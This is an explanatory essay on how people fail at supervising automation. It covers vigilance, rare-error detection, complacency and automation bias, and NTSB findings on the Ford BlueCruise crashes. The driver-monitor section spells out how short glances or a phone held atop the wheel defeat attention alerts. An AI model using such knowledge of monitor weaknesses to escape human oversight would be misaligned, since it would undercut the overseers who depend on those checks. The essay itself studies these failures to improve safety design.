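# Human limits in the use and supervision of computer systems, and what they mean for safety

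## What people do badly when they supervise machines

In human supervision of automated systems, a machine does a task while a person watches for errors and corrects them. Drivers supervise cars that steer themselves, radiologists read scans that software has already marked, and programmers review commands that an AI system proposes to run. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have examined this kind of supervision since the Second World War, first at radar screens and later in aircraft cockpits. Their findings concern any *overseer*, meaning anyone whose job is to notice and correct a system's errors. Engineers use the term *human in the loop* when a person must approve or review what a system does.

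Designers and regulators commonly count the overseer as a safeguard, but how well a person catches errors depends partly on the machine. Suppose a machine errs in one case in 100 and a person catches nine errors in ten. Multiplying the two rates gives one uncaught error in 1,000 cases, but this assumes that the person catches nine in ten whatever the machine does. Experiments going back to the 1940s suggest otherwise. Among other things, people catch a smaller share of errors as errors grow rarer, so improving the machine can weaken the safeguard.

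### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airmen flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to care, but they missed more blips as a flight wore on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He built a laboratory version of the task, the clock test, in which observers watch a pointer step round a dial and report its occasional double steps. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session.

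Psychologists call this fall the *vigilance decrement*. In later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, also reports that a half-hour break or a telephone call in mid-session reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's observers, as did feedback on their performance. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, which is a problem for any design whose safeguard is an instruction to stay alert.

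People may miss a signal because they have trouble distinguishing it from noise or because they need a strong impression before they report one. A count of misses cannot separate these reasons, but signal detection theory, which psychologists took up in the 1950s, can. In this theory, every case gives the observer an impression of some strength. Signals give stronger impressions than noise on average, but the two distributions overlap, so an observer can mistake one for the other. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The *threshold* is the strength at which the observer reports a signal. A *miss* is a signal that falls below the threshold, and a *false alarm* is noise that exceeds it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, without changing sensitivity.

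Much of the vigilance decrement seems to be a rise in the observer's threshold for reporting a signal. The National Academies attribute real losses of sensitivity mainly to very demanding tasks, with faint signals, a fast stream of events or a load on memory. The cause is still disputed. One 1963 study found a shift in threshold, while another that year found a drop in sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* adds a third possible cause, which is that observers may doze, look away or daydream for stretches of a long watch. These lapses reduce both correct reports and false alarms, and they are hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two causes.

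### Rare errors

Mackworth's signals were so brief that an observer could miss one by blinking. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested whether people also miss rare things that stay in view for as long as they care to look. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images much like X-rays of luggage. The experiment compared 2,000 trials in which 2 percent of the images contained a tool with a few hundred in which half did (Wolfe, 2016, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). When tools were rare, the volunteers missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms, a pattern called the *prevalence effect*.

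Expertise does not remove the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe's group had radiologists read 100 mammography cases, half of them with cancer, as a set. Over many months, and with the radiologists' consent, the group also slipped the same cases into a hospital's ordinary workload, where cancer is very rare (North American screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women). There the radiologists missed about 30 percent of the cancers, more than double their miss rate when they read the cases as a set. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists airport screeners and drivers among the others who show the effect. The effect seems to depend on how often each kind of target appears, as well as on how often targets appear overall. In a luggage-screening game, players found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, and 27 percent of those that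 appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

A worked example shows how a perfectly alert person could behave like this. Suppose both kinds of impression follow bell curves of equal width and the observer has a sensitivity of d′ = 2. Let *p* be the share of cases that contain a signal. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, the observer should speak up only when the impression is at least β times as likely to come from a signal as from noise, where

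$$\beta = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

Measured in standard deviations above the average for noise, that rule puts the best threshold at

$$c = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{\ln \beta}{d'}$$

and the share of signals caught is the part of the signal curve that lies above *c*. If half the cases are signals and both errors cost the same, β is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the threshold sits at 1, midway between the curves. If one case in 100 is a signal, β is 99, and the threshold climbs to 3.3, well beyond the average signal.

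| Share of cases with a signal | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Signals caught | False alarms per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | about 790 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 3.3 | 10% | about 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 84% | about 1,580 |

The middle row is the best available policy if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, though it can look like negligence. In 10,000 cases it yields about 90 misses and 5 false alarms. An observer who kept the old threshold of 1 would miss only 16 signals but would raise nearly 1,600 false alarms. So an alert overseer with a sensible threshold can still miss most rare errors. If a miss is instead 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy again catches 84 percent of signals, but it raises about 19 false alarms for each one caught, and few workplaces welcome an employee who is wrong that often.

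The other remedy is better evidence, which raises d′. When one case in 100 is a signal and misses and false alarms count equally, raising d′ from 2 to 3 lifts the catch rate at the best threshold from 10 percent to 49 percent, and a d′ of 4 lifts it to 80 percent. Wolfe's radiologists missed 30 percent of the rare cancers, far fewer than the 90 percent the formula gives for a d′ of 2. People either move their thresholds less than the formula recommends or weigh misses heavily to begin with.

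A recent experiment suggests that inattention plays a much larger role in these misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10 or 50 percent of the displays. After a quarter of the trials, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and when targets were rare, their minds wandered more on the trials that contained one. Once the statistical models included mind wandering, adding prevalence improved most of them very little. Dewis and colleagues rightly don't claim that mind wandering explains everything. In their data, it was associated with more false alarms, whereas rare targets usually lead to fewer, as would be expected if people raised their threshold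 for reporting a target. The experiment also relied on self-reports and very simple displays.

Both causes are probably at work, and they call for different measures. Breaks and shorter shifts help when attention wanders but don't change the threshold. Wolfe reports that most remedies the laboratory tried against the prevalence effect failed. Brief practice with frequent targets and full feedback, just before the search for rare ones, seemed to help by giving people recent experience of finding something.

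### Reliable machines

Unlike a radar observer, the overseer of an automated system is watching a machine with a track record and usually has other work to do. Both differences matter for *complacency*, which means checking a system too little because it has been reliable so far.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 adults on a simple flight simulation. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block, and the participants had to catch any that the routine missed. For half the participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, catching 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some people and nine for others. For the other half, it alternated between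 these two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone that the routine was not completely reliable.

People with the changeable routine were soon catching more than 80 percent of the malfunctions it missed. The detection rate stayed low for people with the constant routine, and it made no significant difference whether they had the good one or the poor one, so the harm came from the routine's constancy. In the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the routine off without replacing it, and the constant group improved but still did not catch up with the changeable group.

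Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran a larger version with 40 people over four half-hour sessions, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. The same gap opened after about 20 minutes, but it vanished when watching the gauges was the only task. Laziness is therefore a poor description of complacency. People with several things to do put their attention where it seemed most useful, and a routine that behaved the same way every time seemed safe to watch less closely.

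Even the better routine in these experiments missed one malfunction in eight, a failure rate no one would tolerate in an aircraft. The 1992 report suggested that complacency could also impair people's performance when a routine that had caught at least 99 percent of malfunctions failed completely, but its experiment did not test a routine that reliable. This is hard to test directly in a laboratory because such a reliable machine produces almost no failures to count.

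### Prompts and silences

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favor a system's output, or its lack of output, over other available evidence. It leads to errors of *omission*, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt, and errors of *commission*, in which a person acts on a wrong prompt.

*Automation*, Linda Skitka's report to NASA, fully describes the classic experiment that she, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights in which they tracked a target, reported passing points on a map and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

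Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid did not report, or 41 percent, while students without an aid missed 0.18, or about 3 percent. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, its users followed it 65 percent of the time, even though they knew the instruments contradicting it were right. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions, and only one person followed none.

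Even so, people with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. A rough estimate from the report's averages is that the aid does more good than harm as long as it fails on fewer than about one event in five. This assumes that all errors matter equally, which is not true in a cockpit. If the aid fails on the dangerous events, it can raise the average score and still make flying less safe.

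Professional pilots did no better in a related trial. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which pilots received a false engine fire message. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs that would confirm a fire. Almost all of the pilots shut the engine down anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that leaving the engine running would be safer if there were no other signs.

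### Too much trust, or too little looking

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes two kinds of explanation for why pilots who know the right rule break it within the hour. On the shortcut account, which Mosier and Skitka favour, people rely on the machine's prompt instead of checking for themselves, because checking takes effort. On the overtrust account, people check, or could easily check, but think the machine is more competent than it is. The two accounts suggest a weak form of the bias, in which the overseer never consults the evidence that contradicts the machine, and a strong form, in which the overseer has seen that evidence but follows the machine anyway.

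For the weak form, Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students used simulated prescribing software. In simple scenarios, wrong advice from the software raised errors of commission by 65.8 percent compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have shown the advice was wrong. For the strong form, they cite a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without help from an AI system. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the system's, which made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. They also cite a trust game in which players had independently judged a partner very unlikely to cooperate. Only 6 percent of these players cooperated, but 44 percent did when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as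 coming from an AI. The same advice attributed to a human expert had no significant effect.

A sceptic can answer that it is reasonable for an unsure expert to defer to a tool with a good record. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust should be judged by how well the tool performs, not by the expert's self-confidence. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system had little data on gig workers but still accepts its high-risk label for one. Their reply is convincing for the loan officer, who has a specific reason to doubt the label, but weaker for the pathologists, whose changes of mind split 29 to 38, not far from even.

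The students in Skitka's study are also evidence against the simplest form of the overtrust account. They put the aid's reliability at about 81 percent when it was really 94 percent, so they underrated it, yet they still followed its wrong instructions. One might argue that their behaviour showed their real trust better than the questionnaire did, but then "overtrust" is only another name for the behaviour it was meant to explain. A remark by Jovchevski and colleagues suggests that overtrust and a lack of attention or effort may each explain compliance in a different kind of workplace. In earlier work by Skitka's group, where the contradicting information was in plain view, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted who would comply. Where people had to look for the information, attention and effort mattered more.

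The remedy depends on whether people fail to look at the evidence or look and still defer to the machine. If they are not looking, the designer should make the evidence easier to check by placing it beside the output and removing competing tasks. If they look and still defer, they need to learn where the machine goes wrong. A general warning will not teach them that, since the students in Skitka's study had been warned and still deferred. In one study that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, telling participants why an aid might err *increased* their trust in it, although they knew that it had made twice as many errors as they had. Jovchevski and colleagues propose adding friction through "reflection machines", which prompt users to examine their reasons, and "defeaters", which are considerations that count against the system's recommendation. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance"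 because it leads managers towards more training or new procedures when the cause may lie elsewhere.

All these remedies aim at *calibrated trust*, reliance that matches how reliable a system is on the task at hand. People can also trust a system too little. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls the neglect of automation that would have helped *disuse*, and traces it commonly to false alarms from designs that ignored how rare the danger was. An alarm with the settings in the bottom row of the table would be false about 19 times in 20. Those settings would be right on paper, but people would soon stop responding to the alarm through habituation, the weakening response to a warning that repeats without consequence. Matching trust to the task at hand is difficult because a system that is right 94 percent of the time overall may be nearly always right on routine cases and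 usually wrong on one odd kind, and the average doesn't show the overseer which kind is on the screen.

### Taking over

An overseer who notices an error must also act on it, often within seconds. That takes *situation awareness*, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided in 1995 into three levels: knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A person who flies or drives by hand gains most of this awareness from the work itself, because each correction shows how the vehicle is responding. Someone who only watches has to build it deliberately, and has to do so for every machine at once if the job's fan-out, the number of machines one person serves, is more than one.

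As a result, people who have only watched a system are less able to take over from it, which is called the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this, also in 1995, with people who made navigation decisions using an expert system that later failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. They attributed the loss of awareness mainly to the change from actively working through information to passively receiving it, and found that people who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness.

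In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why ordinary engineering practice leads to this position. Designers automate whatever they can because they regard people as unreliable. The operator is left with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and must monitor the rest. That means checking a machine that was installed because it does the work better than the operator. If the machine also decides faster, or from more variables, than anyone can follow, the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. A good controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

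Bainbridge pointed out that operators have to take over from automation when something has already gone wrong. The job then calls for more skill than usual, but the automation has removed the daily practice that maintains skill (this loss of skill is now called deskilling). The most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, might therefore need the largest investment in training that person. Bainbridge was writing about process plants and supported the argument with examples, not an experiment. Bainbridge also observed that the automated plants of 1983 ran well partly because their operators had once controlled the process by hand, and doubted that the next generation of operators would have those skills.

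## Drivers supervising hands-free cars in the Ford BlueCruise crashes

In partial automation, which engineers call Level 2, a car steers and controls its speed while the driver must constantly watch for anything the system misses and take over at once. Ford's version, BlueCruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph on highways that Ford has mapped and approved. The driver's grip cannot be used to gauge attention in this mode, so a camera on the steering column tracks the eyes and head, and the system alerts the driver if they look away from the road for too long.

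Within eight days in early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars' automatic systems braked or swerved. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but cannot make rules, reconstructed both crashes from the cars' records. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), attributes both crashes partly to over-reliance on the automation and describes two design features that made over-reliance easy and dangerous.

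### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford east through San Antonio, Texas, following directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in his lane, the middle one of three. The NTSB could not establish why it had stopped, though its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit. The road was straight, lit and nearly empty, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. The Honda was visible from 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A driver ahead of the Ford saw the Honda and changed lanes. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver.

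At that speed a car covers about 33 metres every second and 167 metres in five. The driver-monitoring camera recorded where the man looked over that distance:

| Where the driver looked | Duration | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s | 47 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| Central screen | 1.6 s | 53 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| Central screen | 1.0 s | 33 m |
| Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

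He watched the road for a total of one second out of five, and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. (Another passage of the NTSB report gives the total as 0.4 seconds, but the individual glances listed add up to one second.) He had also triggered two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each by looking away for at least 5 seconds straight. The NTSB concludes that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, although the look that triggered the first alert must have begun a few seconds before that period.

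Whether someone could have recognised a stopped car in 0.4 seconds depends on what they expected to see. The NTSB cites laboratory work in which people spotted road hazards in video clips lasting less than half a second when half the clips contained one. When only 1 percent did, people missed 57 percent of the hazards, another example of the prevalence effect. Hazards are also rare for a driver on an empty highway at night. Recognising that a car is stationary is also harder than seeing the car, because the main clue is how fast its image grows, and that takes time to register.

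The man told Ford afterwards that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". The monitoring software also classed him as attentive for all of the last five seconds, with medium to high confidence, and issued no alert in that time.

### Philadelphia

The second crash is less clear-cut. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, inside a construction zone with a 45 mph limit, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. At about 3:15 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman in a Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72 mph while its driver was getting out and the Prius driver was standing beside it. Both men died.

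The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. Her blood also contained THC, the active chemical in cannabis. An image from the monitoring camera two seconds before impact shows her upright with her eyes open and a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, in her left hand at the top of the steering wheel. She had triggered one alert for looking away, 26 seconds before the crash.

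Her speed also left her less time to react. Given the shape of the road, she could have seen the Elantra for about 5 seconds at 71 mph, compared with nearly 8 seconds at the speed limit. She may have had less time than that, because another car ahead of her could have hidden the stopped vehicles until it swerved around them. The Ford's main automation module saved only two seconds of data from before the impact, too little to show whether that car had blocked her view.

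Ford offered a feature that holds the cruise speed near the posted limit, but BlueCruise worked without it, and drivers could set the feature to allow 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB infers that the feature was off because the car was going faster than 65 mph, the most it would have allowed in a 45 mph zone. If the feature had been on at its loosest setting, the car could still have approached the Elantra at 65 mph.

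### Why the cars did not brake

Ford designed BlueCruise's cruise control to ignore any object that its sensors had not detected moving when the car was travelling above 65 mph. (*Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), an investigation summary by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, puts the cut-off at 62 mph.) This rule covered a car that had stopped before the sensors picked it up, but not one that slowed to a halt in their view. Most drivers would probably expect a system that follows traffic and brakes for it to brake for a stopped car too.

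Ford's reason was false braking. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well but has trouble telling a stopped car from a sign, an overpass or a bridge support. The problem grows with distance, and a fast car has to start braking from further away. A car that brakes hard for a bridge may be hit from behind. Suppose, for illustration, that the sensors mistake one roadside structure in 1,000 for a stopped car, and that a driver passes 10,000 structures for every car stopped in the lane. The system would then brake falsely ten times for each stopped car.

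So Ford's decision was defensible as a choice about the machine's errors, but it left these obstacles to the driver, who is also poor at detecting things that almost never appear. A driver who never encounters a stopped car at 70 mph gets no evidence that the cruise control won't respond to one. Every mile in moving traffic suggests that the system handles the cars ahead.

Both cars also had forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched on. Emergency braking required a confidence rating of 5, the highest on a scale from 0 to 5, based on combined radar and camera data. In the Philadelphia car, the rating stayed at 0 until impact. The sensors detected the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before the crash, at a distance of about 15 metres, and the software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation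 of these systems to respond to a stationary vehicle at high speed and at night, which left the driver as the only dependable defence in those conditions.

The owner's manual did not say that, above 65 mph, the car would not slow for stationary vehicles. It warned that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system and told drivers to watch the road at all times. But it also stated that collision warning and emergency braking could detect vehicles, including stationary ones, at any speed the car could reach, while cautioning that performance might suffer at night. The NTSB nonetheless rules out unfamiliarity with the system as a factor in San Antonio, because the driver had owned the car from new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles and could describe how BlueCruise worked. This shows that he knew he was supposed to watch the road, but not that he knew about the limitation above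 65 mph, which he could not have learned from the manual.

The NHTSA investigation, which covers about 129,000 Mach-Es, drew on 32 crashes and 2,004 non-crash reports across Ford's partial-automation models. Many owners reported that the cruise control had failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle ahead. They often said they had not expected this and had avoided a collision only because they braked hard or emergency braking activated.

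Better automatic emergency braking would reduce the harm without relying on the driver's attention. From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least to begin braking at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated what such braking could have done in the San Antonio crash. A car that can just stop in time from 62 mph has to start braking about 146 feet from the obstacle. A car doing 74 mph that braked equally hard from the same point would still hit the obstacle, but at about 39 mph. According to a study of US crash data that the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76 percent at 74 mph and less than 1 percent at 39 mph.

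### What the driver monitor measured

The driver monitor was meant to ensure that the driver watched for situations the car could not handle. Its alerts began after the driver had looked away from the windshield for 5 continuous seconds. If the driver kept looking away, the alerts escalated to a continuous sound and a physical cue, and finally the car slowed to a crawl or stopped. But looking at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds reset the timer.

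A driver who glanced at the road for 0.2 seconds after every 4.9 seconds of looking elsewhere would never trigger an alert, despite looking away 96 percent of the time. At the San Antonio car's speed, each look away would cover about 164 metres. In the last five seconds before the crash, the San Antonio driver's longest look away was only 1.6 seconds, which is also below the 2-second maximum that NHTSA recommends to designers of in-car screens. The system had no alert for the total time a driver spent looking away over several glances.

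In Philadelphia the monitor failed differently, recording with high confidence that the driver was looking at the road for all of the last five seconds before the crash. NTSB investigators tested the system in November 2024 in a parked Mach-E, with a man posed to match the camera image. When he looked at a phone resting on top of the steering wheel, the software classified him as looking at the windshield, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera was below the phone and could not capture it, so the system could detect the direction of his gaze but not that the phone was in the way.

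The monitor had these faults even though it was comparatively good. Earlier partial-automation systems from other makers inferred attention from the slight force of a hand on the steering wheel. Before a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, the driver had used the automation for 37 minutes, and the car had detected hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. After that crash, the NTSB pressed carmakers to find a better way to monitor attention, and it credits Ford with using a camera and restricting hands-free driving to suitable roads. The American rating organisations Consumer Reports and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had both scored BlueCruise favourably against its competitors.

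Stricter monitoring is feasible. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, reserves its top ratings for cars whose monitors warn the driver after 3 seconds of continuous looking away, and also when shorter looks away add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. That count resets only after the driver watches the road for 2 full seconds. The monitors must also detect a phone held near the top of the wheel. A determined driver might still look away for almost 80 percent of the time, by taking four looks of just under 2.5 seconds with quick glances at the road between them and then watching the road for 2 seconds. But the driver would have to do this about every 13 seconds, and those 2 seconds give a much better chance of noticing a stopped car ahead.

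It is uncertain whether these requirements would have saved the man in the Honda. The records show that the driver looked away for at least 9 of the last 13 seconds before the crash, just short of the 10 that trigger a warning. They do not show how he split the 3 seconds after the second alert between the screen and the road. Another second or two looking at the screen would have triggered a warning shortly before impact, but 2 seconds watching the road would have restarted the count. The 3-second rule would have made both of his earlier alerts come sooner, which might have ended his pattern of looking away earlier.

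In April 2026, the NTSB asked Ford to make its driver monitors warn about accumulated short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone, and time their alerts to keep glances away short. It asked NHTSA to require these monitoring features in every new car with partial automation. It also asked Ford to require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to tighten its speed tolerances. These recommendations are not binding, and progress on earlier ones has been slow. The NTSB first asked NHTSA for driver monitor performance standards in 2020, and NHTSA was still researching them in late 2025. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

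Even a monitor that measured gaze perfectly would miss some failures. The NTSB cites a 2018 study by Trent Victor and colleagues in which some drivers had their eyes on an obstacle and their hands on the wheel but did not avoid it, because they expected the car to. People's minds can also wander while they look at the road, as in Dewis and colleagues' search experiment.

### How much over-reliance explains

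The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely by the navigation display, which resulted from over-reliance on the automation. It lists the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, as contributing factors. For the Philadelphia crash, it names the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, likely by a phone, due to over-reliance on the automation and misuse of it. The contributing factors were the driver's speed, about 27 mph over the limit, and Ford's failure to integrate speed control properly with BlueCruise. The NTSB does not mention the driver monitor in either probable-cause statement, although it criticises the monitor in its findings on both crashes.

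The evidence of over-reliance is much stronger in San Antonio than in Philadelphia. The San Antonio driver was sober, knew the car well and had a reason to look where he was looking, and he seems to have felt that he was driving attentively. The complacency experiments would predict this of someone with a second task. In Philadelphia, the investigators never interviewed the driver and could not determine how well she knew BlueCruise. They inferred over-reliance from the earlier alert and how she seemed to be holding the phone. But a drunk driver using a phone at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone would be dangerous in any car. The automation may have made it easier to hold the phone for longer, and it kept the car in its lane at that speed, but the crash is weak evidence of how partial automation affects a sober driver.

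Paying someone to watch does not solve the problem either, as an earlier crash showed. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and intervene, but the operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber, also worried about false alarms, had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The Tempe car was a prototype meant to drive without help, and its operator was an employee, but the arrangement had the same weakness as BlueCruise, because the company made the car slower to react on account of a person being there, and that person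 was not watching.

### Attention over months of driving

Two crashes cannot show how drivers usually behave, but researchers have recorded people using partial automation on real roads. In the studies that the NTSB reviews, drivers handled phones and in-car screens more often with the automation on than when driving themselves, and their average and longest looks away from the road were longer. One field trial by IIHS researchers and colleagues compared an older and a newer generation of the same maker's system. Drivers did considerably more of this activity with the newer one, which could steer for longer without interruption, so they supervised the better system less well, as the laboratory findings would suggest.

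Experience also changes what drivers think the car can do. Someone who has read the manual starts with a list of warnings, but after months of uneventful driving is left with the impression that the car copes well on, say, a straight road with little traffic. An IIHS study surveyed owners of three makers' systems. All three groups were more likely to do other things while the automation was on than while driving by hand, and thought it was safer to do them then. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 percent for one maker to 52 percent for another. All three systems require constant supervision, so the difference is probably partly due to design and marketing, although the makers' customers may also have differed to begin with.

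Reminders do not seem to train drivers out of this behaviour. In a 2025 study of how drivers adapt to these safeguards, led by Alexandra Mueller of the IIHS, drivers using a system that required hands on the wheel triggered its first-stage warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 60 mph. An alert this frequent may still bring hands back to the wheel each time, but it seems more like a routine part of the drive than a correction. It also gives drivers repeated chances to learn how little they need to do to silence it.

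Another approach is to leave the driver some of the work. In some systems, the driver can steer slightly within the lane without switching the automation off, so the car holds the centre of the lane less exactly. Research cited by the NTSB found that this kept drivers more engaged, because they could feel that the steering was imperfect. This is consistent with Endsley and Kiris's finding that people who kept more control lost less awareness of the situation. BlueCruise permitted shared steering, but neither driver was using it. The benefit is limited to driving with hands on the wheel, and drivers who pay for hands-free driving have chosen to give up that involvement.

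The best available comparison suggests that partial automation does not prevent enough crashes to make up for the attention drivers lose. In 2024, Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS compared crash rates for Nissans and BMWs with partial automation against the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as collision warning and emergency braking. After adjusting for factors such as headlight quality, Cicchino found no lower crash rate in the cars with partial automation, and concluded that it works as a convenience, not a safety feature. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, before BlueCruise existed, so the result may not hold for newer systems. Partial automation depends on the driver to act when it fails. Collision warning and emergency braking act when the driver has failed to, and there is good evidence that they reduce crashes.

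### Counting the crashes

Nobody knows how often cars crash while partial automation is in use. Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report a crash if the system was on within the previous 30 seconds and the crash was serious enough, such as one in which someone died or an airbag deployed. But carmakers can report only the crashes they hear about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an internet forum that Ford staff monitor. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called about it.

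By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 percent of the total. Ford had reported 35, and nine other makers fewer than 10 each. Much of the gap probably comes from how the companies learn of incidents, though Tesla's cars may well crash more often in this mode, or drivers may use it more. Tesla learned of 83 percent of its incidents from data its cars sent automatically. Ford also collects data from its cars, but the programmes it used for BlueCruise did not transmit whether an airbag had opened. Ranking makers by reported crashes would therefore penalise those that are best at detecting them.

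A crash rate also needs a count of miles driven with the system on, which NHTSA does not require. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that Ford announced BlueCruise had passed one billion hands-free miles in the autumn of 2026. Dividing the three deaths from 2024 by that number gives 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles. This rate is weak evidence of safety because it counts only the known deaths from these two crashes, and because hands-free driving is confined to controlled-access highways, where fatal crashes are rarer per mile than on other roads. A fair comparison would need the rate for similar cars driven by people on the same roads.

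Neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on in either crash without Ford's help and a special decoding tool. The NTSB wants new cars with partial automation to notify their makers of reportable crashes and to record what the system and the driver were doing. It asked for standard data on automated driving as early as 2017. NHTSA planned a step towards a recording requirement in 2024 but dropped it the next year.

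More complete reporting would also have to separate crashes that partial automation helped to cause from those in which it was merely on. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and drove into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, the Associated Press reported in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). He had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's partial-automation system, but the car's data indicate that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary notice from July. This differs from relying too much on automation, where a driver fails to act when the car needs help. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable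 cause or explained why he pressed the pedal.

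## Remote operators serving many robotaxis

A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so no one on board can correct its mistakes. It drives itself, but when its software can't resolve something with enough confidence, it sends a question to a person in an office, who may be on another continent. The industry calls this *remote assistance*. Waymo runs robotaxis in six American cities. In February 2026 it had about 3,000 cars and 70 remote operators on duty at any time, or about one operator for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026).

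The operators respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them. Each request goes to a free operator qualified for that kind of question, who looks at the scene, answers, and is then free to take another. Some questions need only a yes or a no. Waymo (2024) explains that in the most complex cases the operator proposes a path, but the car stays in control of the driving and can reject the suggestion. In one of the company's videos, a car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.

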